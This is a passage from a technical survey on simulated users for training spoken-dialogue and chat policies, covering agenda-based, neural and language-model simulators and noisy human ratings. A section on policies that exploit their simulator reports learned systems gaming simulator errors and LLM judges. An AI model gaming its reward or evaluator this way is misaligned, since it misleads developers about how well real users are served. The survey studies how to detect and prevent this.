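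Georgila and colleagues ran each simulated user against a learned booking system and scored the dialogues on slots filled, slots confirmed and length, with a maximum score of 198. The linear model scored 110, the 5-gram 109, the 4-gram 107 and the bigram 71. The linear model predicted real callers much better than the 4-gram but scored about the same, so this score is a poor measure of how realistic a simulated user is. The recordings did not include the callers' goals, so the researchers simulated only callers who wanted a single flight.

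### Adding a goal

Konrad Scheffler and Steve Young gave each simulated user a goal, which was a table of slots and values that stayed fixed for the whole dialogue. The designer also drew a network of every path a user might take. At some points in the network, the program chose the path at random, with probabilities estimated from recordings, and at others the goal determined it. In a cinema-booking example, the program first chose at random whether the user mumbled something unintelligible. If not, the goal determined whether the user asked for a list of films or for showtimes.

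This keeps the user consistent, but someone has to draw a new network for each task. Olivier Pietquin avoided the network by making Levin's probabilities depend on the user's goal and on a simple memory of how often the user had already mentioned each detail. He set the probabilities by hand.

### The agenda

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) replaced the network with an agenda, a stack of things the user still has to say. The user's goal consists of constraints, such as food=Chinese, and requests, such as the phone number.

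1. Draw a goal at random from the system's database.
2. Fill the stack with an inform act for each constraint, then a request act for each request, and put bye() at the bottom.
3. When a system act arrives, update the goal. If the system gives a requested detail about a venue that meets the constraints, record it. The program may also add a constraint or relax one, for example when the system reports that nothing matches.
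4. Push one act onto the stack for each item in the system act. The program draws the act at random, with probabilities that depend on the item and the goal. It may draw an empty act.
5. Remove empty acts, duplicates and requests the system has already answered.
6. Draw a number n, take the top n acts off the stack, and send them as the user's reply. Repeat from step 3 until the user says goodbye.

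Two sets of probabilities govern the stack. The first is P(n), which determines how much the user says at once. The second governs the pushes. If the system act a has M items, the new stack has probability

$$P(A'' \mid a, A', G'') = \prod_{i=1}^{M} P(\text{push}_i \mid a_i, G'')$$

where A′ is the stack before the pushes, A″ is the stack after them, and G″ is the updated goal. The acts already on the stack stay where they are, so the designer only has to specify how a user reacts to one item at a time.

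### Three turns with one caller

Suppose the simulated caller wants a cheap Chinese restaurant and its phone number, and that n is 1 with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.3 and 3 with probability 0.1. These numbers and the dialogue are invented.

| Point in the call | Stack, from the top |
|---|---|
| Start | inform(food=Chinese), inform(price=cheap), request(name), request(phone), bye() |
| After the caller's first reply | inform(price=cheap), request(name), request(phone), bye() |
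| After the system mishears the food and asks about price | deny(food=Indian, food=Chinese), inform(price=cheap), request(name), request(phone), bye() |
| After the caller's second reply | request(name), request(phone), bye() |
| After the system offers a suitable restaurant | request(phone), bye() |
| After the caller's third reply | bye() |

The system's greeting adds only an empty act, which step 5 removes. The program draws n = 1, and the caller asks for Chinese food. The error model turns "Chinese" into "Indian", so the system replies, "Indian food. What price range?"

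That system act has two items. Indian food contradicts the goal, so the program draws one of several corrections, such as a plain "no" or a repeat of the right value. Here it draws a deny act that does both. It answers the price question by pushing inform(price=cheap), and step 5 removes the older copy. The program then draws n = 2, and the caller says, "No, Chinese, and something cheap." If it had drawn n = 1, the caller would have corrected only the food, and the price would have stayed on the stack, which works as a simple memory, for a later turn.

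Next, the system offers a cheap Chinese restaurant by name. The restaurant meets the constraints, so the program records the name and deletes the request for it. The program then draws n = 1, and the caller asks for the phone number. After the system gives the number, only the goodbye is left.

If the program had drawn n = 2 for the third reply, the caller would have asked for the number and said goodbye in the same reply. Schatzmann and colleagues say a full model should make n depend on the stack and learn its probabilities from data, which would make this unlikely. For a first version, they allowed any distribution that favours small values of n.

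The stack also helps early in training, when the policy is close to random. A user with an agenda can carry on with its request even when the system's last act makes no sense, whereas a bigram user can only react to that act. The agenda also makes the user unusually reliable, because a constraint stays on the stack until the user has stated it. The simulated caller in Thomson and Young's experiment likewise always supplied missing details.

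### The 2007 trial

Schatzmann and colleagues set every probability by hand and used the simulator to train the HIS dialogue manager from a random policy. With the usual +20/−1 reward, the average score levelled off at about 14 after roughly 25,000 simulated dialogues.

Forty people, including non-native speakers, then held 160 dialogues with the system, looking for hotels, bars and restaurants in a fictitious town. The recogniser got 29.8% of words wrong, but the system recommended a venue that met every constraint in 145 dialogues, or 90.6%, after an average of 5.59 turns.

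The trial showed that a policy could learn from a simulated user built without any recorded dialogues and still work with people. But it did not compare that policy with another, and every task had a solution. *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009) later reported a study with 36 people in which a policy trained on the agenda-based simulator had higher completion rates and satisfaction scores than a hand-written one.

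### Fitting the probabilities to recordings

Recordings contain what callers said but not their agendas. In *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young estimated the hidden stacks with expectation-maximisation, an iterative method for data with unobserved parts. The method starts with arbitrary push probabilities. For each recorded dialogue, it finds the sequences of stacks that could have produced the caller's acts and weights each sequence by its probability under the current values. It then re-estimates the push probabilities from the weighted counts and repeats.

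The difficulty is that there are about 10^20 possible stacks, and a model that allowed any change from one stack to another would need about 10^50 probabilities. Allowing only pushes reduces this to about 10^13. The researchers then grouped the user's possible situations into 20 types and the possible pushes into 20 more, which left 400 probabilities. In one illustration, when the system asks for a slot, the user gives it with probability 0.5, gives a different one with probability 0.4 and ignores the question with probability 0.1.

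The simulator was fitted to the 160 dialogues from the trial. Real callers finished in 3.30 turns on average, the fitted simulator in 3.38 and the hand-set one in 4.04. The figure for real callers comes from 84 of the same 160 dialogues, those with few recognition errors, so this comparison doesn't show how well the fitted simulator would match new callers.

This method did not scale well to users who change their goals midway. In *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation* (2010), Keizer, Gašić and colleagues kept most of the rules handwritten but had the simulator choose at random at 23 points, using 27 probabilities. For example, a simulated user who hears a suitable offer might accept it or change the goal. To fit the probabilities, they gave the simulator each system act from 541 recorded dialogues, ran it many times, and counted the choices that led to what the real caller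 had said.

On 175 other dialogues, the fitted simulator used each type of act about as often as real callers did, while the handwritten version's frequencies were much further off. But the fitted simulator was no better at predicting a caller's particular reply. About 44% of the items in its replies matched those in the real reply, compared with 45% for the handwritten version. In 41% of turns, no combination of choices could produce the real caller's act, even when the simulator had the correct goal and agenda. Better probabilities cannot fix this, because the simulator's rules do not include those replies.

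### Simulating the recogniser

Every act a simulated caller produces then passes through the error model. PyDial's simplest error model corrupts each entry in the list of guesses with a fixed probability, the error rate, by randomly changing the act type, the slot or the value. At an error rate of 30%, inform(food=Chinese) might become inform(food=Indian) or inform(area=north). Another version uses error statistics from a collection of real dialogues.

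Errors can also enter earlier, during speech recognition. In *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies*, Fazel-Zarandi, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of simulating these errors, using 64,830 user turns from an Amazon system that talks about films. One converts the user's words to synthetic speech, adds recorded household noise and runs a real recogniser on the result. The other replaces words and short phrases with those the recogniser confused them with in transcribed recordings, at the same rates.

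The researchers tuned the synthetic speech to produce about as many errors as real calls, but the mix of errors differed. Missing words made up 58% of errors with synthetic speech, compared with 33% for the real recogniser and 31% with word swapping. The synthetic speech probably lost more words because accents and other factors also cause errors in real calls, so matching the total with noise alone sometimes drowned out the speech.

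The policy also needs a confidence score, which word swapping doesn't produce. An older method drew a score at random from those of correct or incorrect recognitions, and its correlation with the real scores was 0.38. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.78 by training a model to predict the score from the original and misheard words. But the predicted scores clustered around the average, so a policy would train on few very high or very low scores. Predicting a range and drawing a real score from within it gave a slightly lower correlation, 0.74, but a much more realistic spread.

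The researchers also trained a classifier to tell simulated recogniser output from real output. Without the scores, its accuracy was about 60% for word swapping, where guessing would give 50%. With the scores, accuracy rose to 75% for the version that drew from a range and 88% for the one that predicted the score directly.

### Users that write text

Neural dialogue systems often take text as input, but a simulator that produces dialogue acts can't supply it. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation* (2018) describes a simulator that produces text. A handwritten program converts the user's goal and the system's acts into numbers, and a neural network uses them to generate a reply word by word. The network learned from conversations between people and a restaurant system, and didn't need dialogue-act labels for the callers' sentences. Some callers changed their minds partway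 through, so the researchers rewrote the goal labels to let the simulator change its goal too. In tests with people, a policy trained with this simulator beat one trained with an agenda-based simulator.

A developer can build a simulated user by giving a large language model a prompt that describes the person, the goal, which details to hold back until asked, and when to stop. The model writes the user's side of the conversation, and the system under training writes the other. The second model in Li, Wu and Meng's experiment played the user this way. A developer who has transcripts can also fine-tune the model on them, with the goal as part of its input, to produce the person's messages rather than the assistant's replies, as is usual for a chat model.

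RLHF needs a simulated user only when developers train a model over several turns. The older designs remain in use. The Web Conference's 2024 tutorial, *user simulation for evaluating*, focused on interpretable models. IAI Group's *Agenda-based simulator*, the documentation for a later toolkit, describes using the 2007 stack to simulate people looking for a film.

The designs differ in which parts the designer specifies and which come from data.

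| Simulator | Goal | Next act | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | None | Counts from recordings | None |
| Scheffler and Young | Fixed table of slots | Handwritten network, some probabilities from recordings | None |
| Agenda, 2007 | Drawn from the database | Handwritten rules and probabilities | None |
| Agenda, fitted | Drawn from the database | Handwritten rules, probabilities from recordings | None |
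| Neural, 2018 | Generated by the simulator | Learned from recordings | Learned from recordings |
| Prompted language model | Written in the prompt | General training, guided by the prompt | General training |
| Fine-tuned language model | Part of the input | General training and transcripts | General training and transcripts |

A language model can produce replies that no rule anticipated, which removes the limit Keizer and colleagues found. But the goal is only text in the model's input, and no rule forces the replies to agree with it. They may therefore contradict the goal, as the bigram caller's did in 1997, though this is much less likely because the model generates each reply from the goal and the whole conversation so far.

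## Policies that exploit their simulator

Every simulated user differs from real callers in some situations, and reinforcement learning tends to find those situations. Suppose a policy π earns an average return J_real(π) with people and J_sim(π) with the simulator. Then

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

where e(π) is the simulator's error, the amount by which it overrates that policy. Training raises the sum, whether the gain comes from better service or from a larger error. The learned BUDS policy's premature offers came from such an error. In invented numbers, a careful policy might earn 13 both in simulation and with people, while a hasty one earns 14 in simulation and 10 with people. Training picks the hasty policy. A test on the same simulator then reports a gain of 1 point, although real callers have lost 3.

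Errors in the user's replies also add up over a dialogue. For a fixed policy and a dialogue of H turns, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove that

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

R_max is the largest possible reward for one turn, and δ_i measures how far the simulated user's reply probabilities at turn i are from a real user's. An unrealistic reply at the first turn changes the rest of the conversation, so in a conversation of H turns it counts H times, while one at the last turn counts once. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten.

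The 2013 review of POMDP systems warns that policies exploit their simulators and suggests training on one simulator and testing on another. A policy that did well only by exploiting errors in the first simulator should then do worse, but only if the second simulator has different errors.

### Testing on another simulator

In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues proposed this test, called cross-model evaluation, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. Researchers at the time normally tested a policy on the same simulator they had used to train it.

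The study fitted three simulated callers, the bigram model, Levin's model and Pietquin's model, to the same 697 recorded travel bookings. Only Pietquin's model had a goal. The study trained a policy with each caller to book a single flight, using the usual +20/−1 reward. In every turn, the policy could ask for, explicitly confirm, implicitly confirm or ignore each of four slots. The test score gave 25 points for each slot filled and another 25 for each slot confirmed, and subtracted 1 for each system action, so the maximum was just under 200.

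The policy trained on the bigram simulator scored 129.9 on that simulator, while the best of the four hand-written systems in the recordings scored 108.2. On Pietquin's simulator, the same policy scored 62.9. The policies trained on the other two simulators did not show this kind of drop, and on the bigram simulator they scored about as well as the policy trained on it.

The bigram policy exploited an error in its simulated caller. In many states, the policy only repeated a value back to the caller, without asking anything. The bigram model had learned that callers reply to turns containing an implicit confirmation, presumably because those turns often asked a question as well, so its simulated caller replied even when there was no question. The other two simulated callers seldom replied to a bare confirmation of a correct value, so with them the policy spent several turns getting no response.

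Cross-model evaluation missed another fault because all three simulators shared it. Every learned policy opened by asking for all four slots at once. On average, the learned policies asked for more than 90% of the unknown slots in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. Real callers would probably answer only some of the questions or hang up, and the recogniser would make more mistakes with long answers. None of the simulators modelled these problems, and Schatzmann and colleagues think this omission accounts for part of the learned policies' high scores.

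They also tested the policies without a simulator, by measuring how closely the system's actions in each of 643 recorded dialogues matched a learned policy and whether closer matches had higher scores. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy, which was not statistically significant. This ranking agrees with the cross-model test. But none of the recorded systems asked for everything at once, so the recordings can't show how callers would have reacted to that.

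### Does the test predict results with people?

*Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) reports both a cross-model test and a trial on real users. The researchers trained five restaurant policies on their neural simulator, which had learned to write users' sentences from recordings, and five on the agenda-based simulator. They then tested two policies from each group with people, in 250 dialogues per policy. In the table, the simulator columns give the average success rate of five policies after 4,000 training dialogues, and the last column gives the rates for the two that people tried.

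| Trained on | Tested on neural simulator | Tested on agenda-based simulator | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural simulator | 96.6% | 94.0% | 91.8%, 93.4% |
| Agenda-based simulator | 45.5% | 99.5% | 90.0%, 88.5% |

The cross-model test suggested that policies trained on the agenda-based simulator would fail more than half the time. With people, they succeeded about 89% of the time, some 3 points less than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The human trial was easier in that every task had a solution. Still, the neural simulator seems to have penalized the agenda-trained policies for things that real users tolerated. The test may have ranked the simulators correctly, but it greatly exaggerated the difference between them.

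The tests with people also gave a hint about which policy to deploy. For each training simulator, people tested the policy that did best on the neural simulator and the one that did best on the agenda-based simulator. In both cases, the policy that did best on the simulator it had not trained on was also better with people, by about 1.5 points. That difference is too small to be reliable, but it is consistent with another sign of overfitting. The five policies trained on the neural simulator succeeded with the agenda-based one 97.3% of the time after 1,000 dialogues and 94.0% after 4,000, and all five got worse.

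In 2019, Weiyan Shi and colleagues compared six simulators that differed in how they chose and worded the user's replies. They asked people to rate the simulated dialogues and to talk to the systems trained with the simulators, so they could assess how realistic a simulator looked separately from how useful it was for training.

### When a crude simulator was enough

A more realistic simulator does not always produce a better policy. *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning* (Ai, Tetreault and Litman, 2007) used simulated users to generate dialogues for learning an MDP policy. When training data were sparse, a simulated user that explored the dialogue states at random, within certain constraints, did as well as or better than a more complex model. This is probably because a simulated user that does only what most people do generates little data about unusual states,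 which leaves little basis for choosing actions there. NJFun's designers had similarly collected data on a wider range of states by making the system's choices random.

Ai (2009), in *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development*, concluded that learning a policy does not always require a realistic simulated user. For testing a system, however, a simulated user that statistically reproduced people's behaviour gave performance measures similar to those from real users. Ai limited these conclusions to the task and resources of the study.

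Randomness without constraints worked less well. In *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, Lemon and Liu (2007) trained policies for a three-slot system on two kinds of simulated user. The cooperative user replied with probabilities taken from recordings, and the uncooperative user chose any act, including silence, with equal probability. They trained policies with each kind of user at a low and a high rate of recognition errors. The table gives average rewards over 1,000 test dialogues, including a penalty of 5 per turn.

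| Tested on | Trained: cooperative, few errors | Trained: cooperative, many errors | Trained: uncooperative, few errors | Trained: uncooperative, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, few errors | 73.7 | 74.7 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| Cooperative, many errors | 49.6 | 50.1 | 21.1 | 25.4 |
| Uncooperative, few errors | 23.7 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| Uncooperative, many errors | 10.0 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 10.2 |

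For a given kind of user, training with many errors gave a higher reward than training with few in seven of the eight comparisons, including some where errors were rare in the test. The gains are mostly small, but training with many errors is practical advice because a developer seldom knows the error rate in advance. Training on the wrong kind of user did much more harm than training with the wrong error rate. Policies trained on the uncooperative user earned 19 to 29 points less with cooperative users than policies trained on cooperative ones. The table doesn't support Lemon and Liu's claim that policies trained on uncooperative users transfer well to cooperative users but not the reverse. They did not test any of the policies with people.

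### Language models as customers

Developers now often use large language models as simulated users. τ-bench, for example, tests AI agents on customer service for an airline and a retailer. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the database ends in the expected state, and 0 otherwise.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the benchmark's 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent. Their index of how closely a simulator matches people runs from 0 to 100 and averages six measures: tone, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer handles clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate, and the ratings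 the customer gives afterwards. Comparing one group of people with another gave an index of 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except among OpenAI's models.

The simulated customers were too easy to serve. The agent succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with them, compared with 63.6% with people. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers tended to state names, order numbers and dates up front, whereas a person might begin with "I need help with a return" and wait for questions. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulated customers politely tried something else.

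The reward was no better a guide to customers' opinions. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They rated efficiency and overall quality almost the same in both groups. Some of this disagreement comes from flaws in the reward, which can't distinguish a failure from a correct refusal under company policy. Auditors have also found errors in the benchmark's tasks. But customers can't see the database, so they can also be wrong, as some callers were in the BUDS trial. Because a database check and a customer's opinion measure different things, a policy trained on either could neglect the other.

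A language model's survey answers do not replace the customer's own. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

### Training against a prompted user

Zhou and colleagues did not train an agent, so their study shows what a policy could exploit but not whether it would. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small language model with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model prompted to play a person with a given aim. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. After each conversation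 of up to five exchanges, two other language models scored the assistant, and the average of their scores was its reward.

Training with the prompted user raised the assistant's score against that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The researchers then had 283 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two anonymous assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. People preferred this assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with the prompted user.

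An earlier cross-model test had supported the same conclusion. The assistant trained on the prompted user and the one trained on the fine-tuned user both scored about 88.5 when tested with the prompted user. With a third simulated user, fine-tuned on newer conversations, the first scored 73.0 and the second 82.8. This matches the 2005 pattern, in which a policy trained on a weak simulator fails on a better one, but a policy trained on the better simulator does not fail on the weak one.

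The untrained assistant scored only 61.1 with that third user, so training on the prompted user raised the judges' scores even with an unfamiliar and more realistic user. People noticed no improvement, however. Some of the gain probably came from learning what the judges liked, though the people also had different tasks.

Training with a simulated user can also make an assistant worse. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to edit documents and solve mathematics problems with a simulated user who had the right answer. Users simulated by prompting a language model tended to accept wrong work or give the answer away. After training with one, the model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 82.3% to 89.3%, but its score for how well its documents matched the target text fell from 32.2 to 26.1. The conversations also became much longer.

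### Repairing the simulator

The easiest fix is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues wrote one that described how real customers had behaved and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated user's habits became more like people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Suh and colleagues had more success on a benchmark of real users' requests, where language models graded the responses. The assistant trained with the basic prompted user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised this to 59.9%, and giving the simulated user a personality trait, such as impatience, raised it to 61.3%. Training with the fine-tuned user gave 68.4%. Suh and colleagues did not test the two improved prompts with people.

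Telling a model to write like a person may change the length of its messages without changing what it asks for. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) studied simulated users of a conversational search engine. A prompted model wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for people. On a difficult set of questions, the human queries found nothing relevant in 86% of turns. In those same turns, the prompted model's queries found something relevant 57% of the time, which made the search engine look much better than it was. Prompting for short messages reduced this bias but did not remove it. After fine-tuning on human messages, a small model's queries found something relevant in only 14% of those turns, and its remaining bias was too small to detect.

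A fine-tuned user simulator, however, may lose track of its task. The four models in the τ-bench study fine-tuned to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, well below the best prompted models. One of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's low success rates with these models to the models' poor grasp of complicated instructions. The two results are compatible because a τ-bench customer has to keep to a detailed goal, whereas the users in Suh and colleagues' experiment only had to pursue a general aim.

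A larger model did not make a prompted user significantly more useful for training, but a larger fine-tuned user produced a better assistant. The assistant trained with a 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned user beat the untrained assistant 67.9% of the time on the benchmark, and the one trained with a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned user beat it 75.0% of the time.

Another remedy is to train the policy on a mix of simulators, so that it cannot adapt to just one. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, sorted real and simulated conversations into 500 types of user behaviour and compared how often each type occurred. Their measure is 0 when the frequencies match exactly. For coding conversations, it was 0.028 between two sets of real users and 0.246 for the closest of 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Choosing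 at random between Gemini and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered it to 0.226. Mixing helped only when the simulators differed, and most of them behaved alike. In coding conversations, even Gemini thanked the assistant too much and rarely wrote curt messages as real users do. As in 2005, testing a policy on several simulators would not expose an error they share.

The table compares the evidence for each approach.

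| Work | Approach | Trained a policy or assistant | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schatzmann and colleagues | Test on other simulators | Yes | Recorded calls |
| Lemon and Liu | Train with more errors | Yes | None |
| Kreyssig and colleagues | Learn the user from recordings | Yes | 1,000 new dialogues |
| Zhou and colleagues | Describe real behaviour in the prompt | No | 451 people playing customers |
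| Suh and colleagues | Fine-tune the user on real messages | Yes | 283 people, writing tasks only |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tune the user on simulated conversations | Yes | None reported |
| Mehri and colleagues | Mix simulators | No | Logged conversations |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Fine-tune the user on human messages | No | Human-written messages, three annotators |

Wang and colleagues' repair was to fine-tune the simulated user, which raised the document score to 34.6 and mathematics accuracy to 91.5%. They describe this user as aligned with human behaviour, but the conversations for fine-tuning came from a larger language model playing the user. The experiment shows that a better simulated user trains a better assistant, but not whether the improvement would carry over to people.

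Only Kreyssig and colleagues (2018) and Suh and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a repaired simulator and then tested them with people. Both learned the user's side from real conversations and compared their simulator with the usual one of the time. In 2018 that was the handwritten agenda-based simulator, and policies trained with it did almost as well with people. In 2026 it was a prompted chat model, and training with it produced no improvement that people could detect. The handwritten simulator was crude, but it corrected every mistake, whereas prompted chat models often accept them. Suh and colleagues propose scoring a simulator by the assistants it trains, which extends the earlier dialogue research. This is the most direct of these tests, but it takes the most resources.

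Recent work on simulated users continues the earlier research. Mehri and colleagues cite the AT&T simulators of 1997 and 2000, and Zhou and colleagues begin their history with similar systems, though they take the term "sim-to-real gap" from robotics. The recent work also faces the same problem, which is that the policy learns from an imitation of a person's replies.

The equation at the start of this section also applies to RLHF, with e(π) as the reward model's error. The KL penalty limits how far training can exploit that error, and most telephone systems had no such protection. The remedy from 2005 carries over too. Suh and colleagues used two language models as judges in training and three different ones for the benchmark, because an assistant can overfit to its judges' biases. Developers who train an assistant over several turns with a simulated user and a learned judge have to deal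 with errors in both.

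## Learning from real users whose feedback is unreliable

Training on real callers avoids the simulator's errors but makes the reward harder to compute, because on a public telephone service only the caller knows the goal. A simulator sets the user's goal itself, so it can check whether the system met it.

A dialogue system can ask users whether it gave them what they wanted, but their answers are unreliable. Young and colleagues say in their 2013 review that many users will report success just to be polite, and that others will report failure because they expected far too much of the system. Many callers also hang up as soon as they have what they need. Su, Gašić and Young (2018) say in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* that paid callers forget parts of the task they were given and worry that their answers will affect their pay.

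When researchers assign a caller a task, they can check the system's answers against it, but this check can be unfair to the system. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the caller has to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system offers a restaurant called Cote, and the caller asks only for the number. The call fails the check because the system never gave the address, even though the system answered every question and the caller considered the call a success.

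Young and colleagues concluded that learning from real users would not be truly effective until sensors could reliably measure a caller's emotional state. They based this partly on an experiment their group at Cambridge had run two years earlier.

### Training on 2,960 calls

In 2011, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues trained the HIS restaurant guide with human callers, starting from a random policy (*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*). They recruited 252 callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Over 24 days, the callers made 2,960 calls with set tasks, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television. At the end of each call, they pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. These ratings determined success in the usual +20/−1 reward, and GP-SARSA updated the policy after every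 call.

After 680 calls, callers rated the policy about as highly as one fully trained on a simulator that had taken several person-years to develop. Over the rest of the trial, though, the success rate rose and fell in a slow cycle of about 1,500 calls. Around call 1,500, the callers' ratings also began to diverge from the check against the task. Speech recognition had got worse by then, but that did not explain why.

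The researchers then compared ratings with completed tasks for three policies.

| | Random policy | Policy during training | Simulator-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Caller rated the call a success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| System completed the task | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Rated a success when complete | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Rated a success when incomplete | 26% | 57% | 68% |

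Callers noticed failures when the system behaved erratically but often missed them when it sounded competent. The people who played customers on τ-bench were about as lenient with language-model agents. Some of the incomplete calls were like the Cote example, so not every lenient rating was a mistake.

The last two rows also show that lenient ratings weaken the incentive to complete the task as the system improves. With the random policy, completing the task raised the chance of a good rating by 54 percentage points, which is worth 10.8 points of reward. With the simulator-trained policy, it raised the chance by only 26 percentage points, worth 5.2. An extra turn to get a missing detail under the simulator-trained policy must therefore raise the chance of completion by more than 19 percentage points to offset the turn penalty, compared with 5 if ratings were accurate.

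Random errors are less harmful in principle, because they average out over enough dialogues. But GP-SARSA is useful because it learns from few dialogues. In a simulation, Gašić and colleagues found that misunderstanding the user up to half the time lowered the success rate only slightly, while giving the wrong reward 30% of the time lowered it much more. GP-SARSA allows for noise in the reward but assumes that the amount stays constant, and here the errors changed as the policy improved.

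The researchers also retrained policies on 1,952 of the recorded calls. In 1,362 of them, the caller's rating agreed with the check against the task. A policy trained on only those 1,362 calls performed better with a simulated user than one trained on all 1,952.

### Keeping only the calls where both measures agree

*On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013) applied this filter during training. The policy learned from a call only if the caller's rating matched the check. Of 1,274 calls, 1,081 passed. Learning was smooth this time, and the resulting policy beat two others trained on a simulator.

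| Training | Test calls | Success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated dialogues | 400 | 93.5% | 12.5 |
| 100,000 simulated dialogues | 397 | 91.2% | 11.6 |
| 1,000 dialogues with people | 410 | 96.8% | 13.4 |

The 3.3-point lead over the better simulator-trained policy is about twice its standard error. Training on ten times as many simulated dialogues did not improve the policy and may have made it worse, perhaps because it overfitted the simulator.

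The filter may not be the only reason the learning was smooth. The researchers had also switched from HIS to BUDS, which gave the policy 129 features instead of four, and had changed GP-SARSA to explore more. The 2011 retraining is better evidence for the filter because only the data differed.

The filter discards 15% of the calls here and 30% of those in the 2011 retraining. It also works only if the researchers know the caller's task, so a public service cannot use it.

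### A judge trained on simulated calls

Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, replaced the filter with a neural network that predicts success from the dialogue alone. They defined success as giving callers everything they asked for, regardless of what was on the task sheet, so the Cote call would count as a success. They got labelled examples from the agenda-based simulated user, which always asks for everything in its goal, so a check against the goal gives the right label.

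The network is recurrent, which means it reads the dialogue one turn at a time and updates an internal summary. For each turn, its input is 617 numbers representing the user's most likely act, the belief state, the system's act and the turn number. After the last turn, it outputs a probability of success, and the policy receives the 20 points if that probability is above 0.5. After training on 18,000 simulated dialogues, it labelled more than 93% of new simulated ones correctly.

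The researchers then trained three policies with this judge and three with the filter, each on 500 usable calls from paid callers. With the filter, it took about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones. In 600 test calls, callers rated 89.5% of calls with the judge-trained policies successful, compared with 84.9% for the filter-trained ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the judge did at least as well without being given the task.

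This method still depends on a simulator, because the judge learns from simulated failures. Su, Gašić and Young later found that simulated users in failed dialogues mostly carried on until the 30-turn limit, whereas real callers gave up whenever they lost patience. A judge trained on the simulated failures might therefore not recognize a failure when a caller hangs up in frustration after four turns.

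*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs and the Impact on Dialogue* (2020) also does not need the user's goal, because it predicts interaction quality, as in the earlier work on the Pittsburgh bus service. An estimator trained on bus dialogues without task information worked as a reward in five other domains, with good task success and user satisfaction.

### Asking only when the judge is unsure

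The 2016 method by Su and colleagues also works without the simulator. The judge and the policy learn together from callers. After each call, the judge asks for a rating only if it can't predict what the rating would be.

1. **Embed the dialogue.** A neural network reads 74 numbers per turn, in both directions, and averages its internal states into one vector of 64 numbers, d. The researchers had trained it beforehand on 8,565 recorded calls by having a second network reconstruct each dialogue from its vector. This needs no ratings.
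2. **Estimate the chance of success.** A Gaussian process, the method GP-SARSA uses for Q-values, gives the dialogue a hidden score with mean μ and variance σ², based on the ratings of similar dialogues. The probability of success is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.
3. **Decide whether to ask.** The program asks for a rating if the probability lies between 1 − λ and λ. The threshold λ starts at 1, so the program asks every caller at first, and falls to 0.85 over the first 50 calls.
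4. **Compute the reward.** If the caller gives a rating, the program uses it for the reward and adds it to the judge's data. Otherwise it uses the judge's prediction. GP-SARSA then updates the policy with the usual +20/−1 reward.

The kernel, which measures how similar two dialogues are, includes a term for careless ratings:

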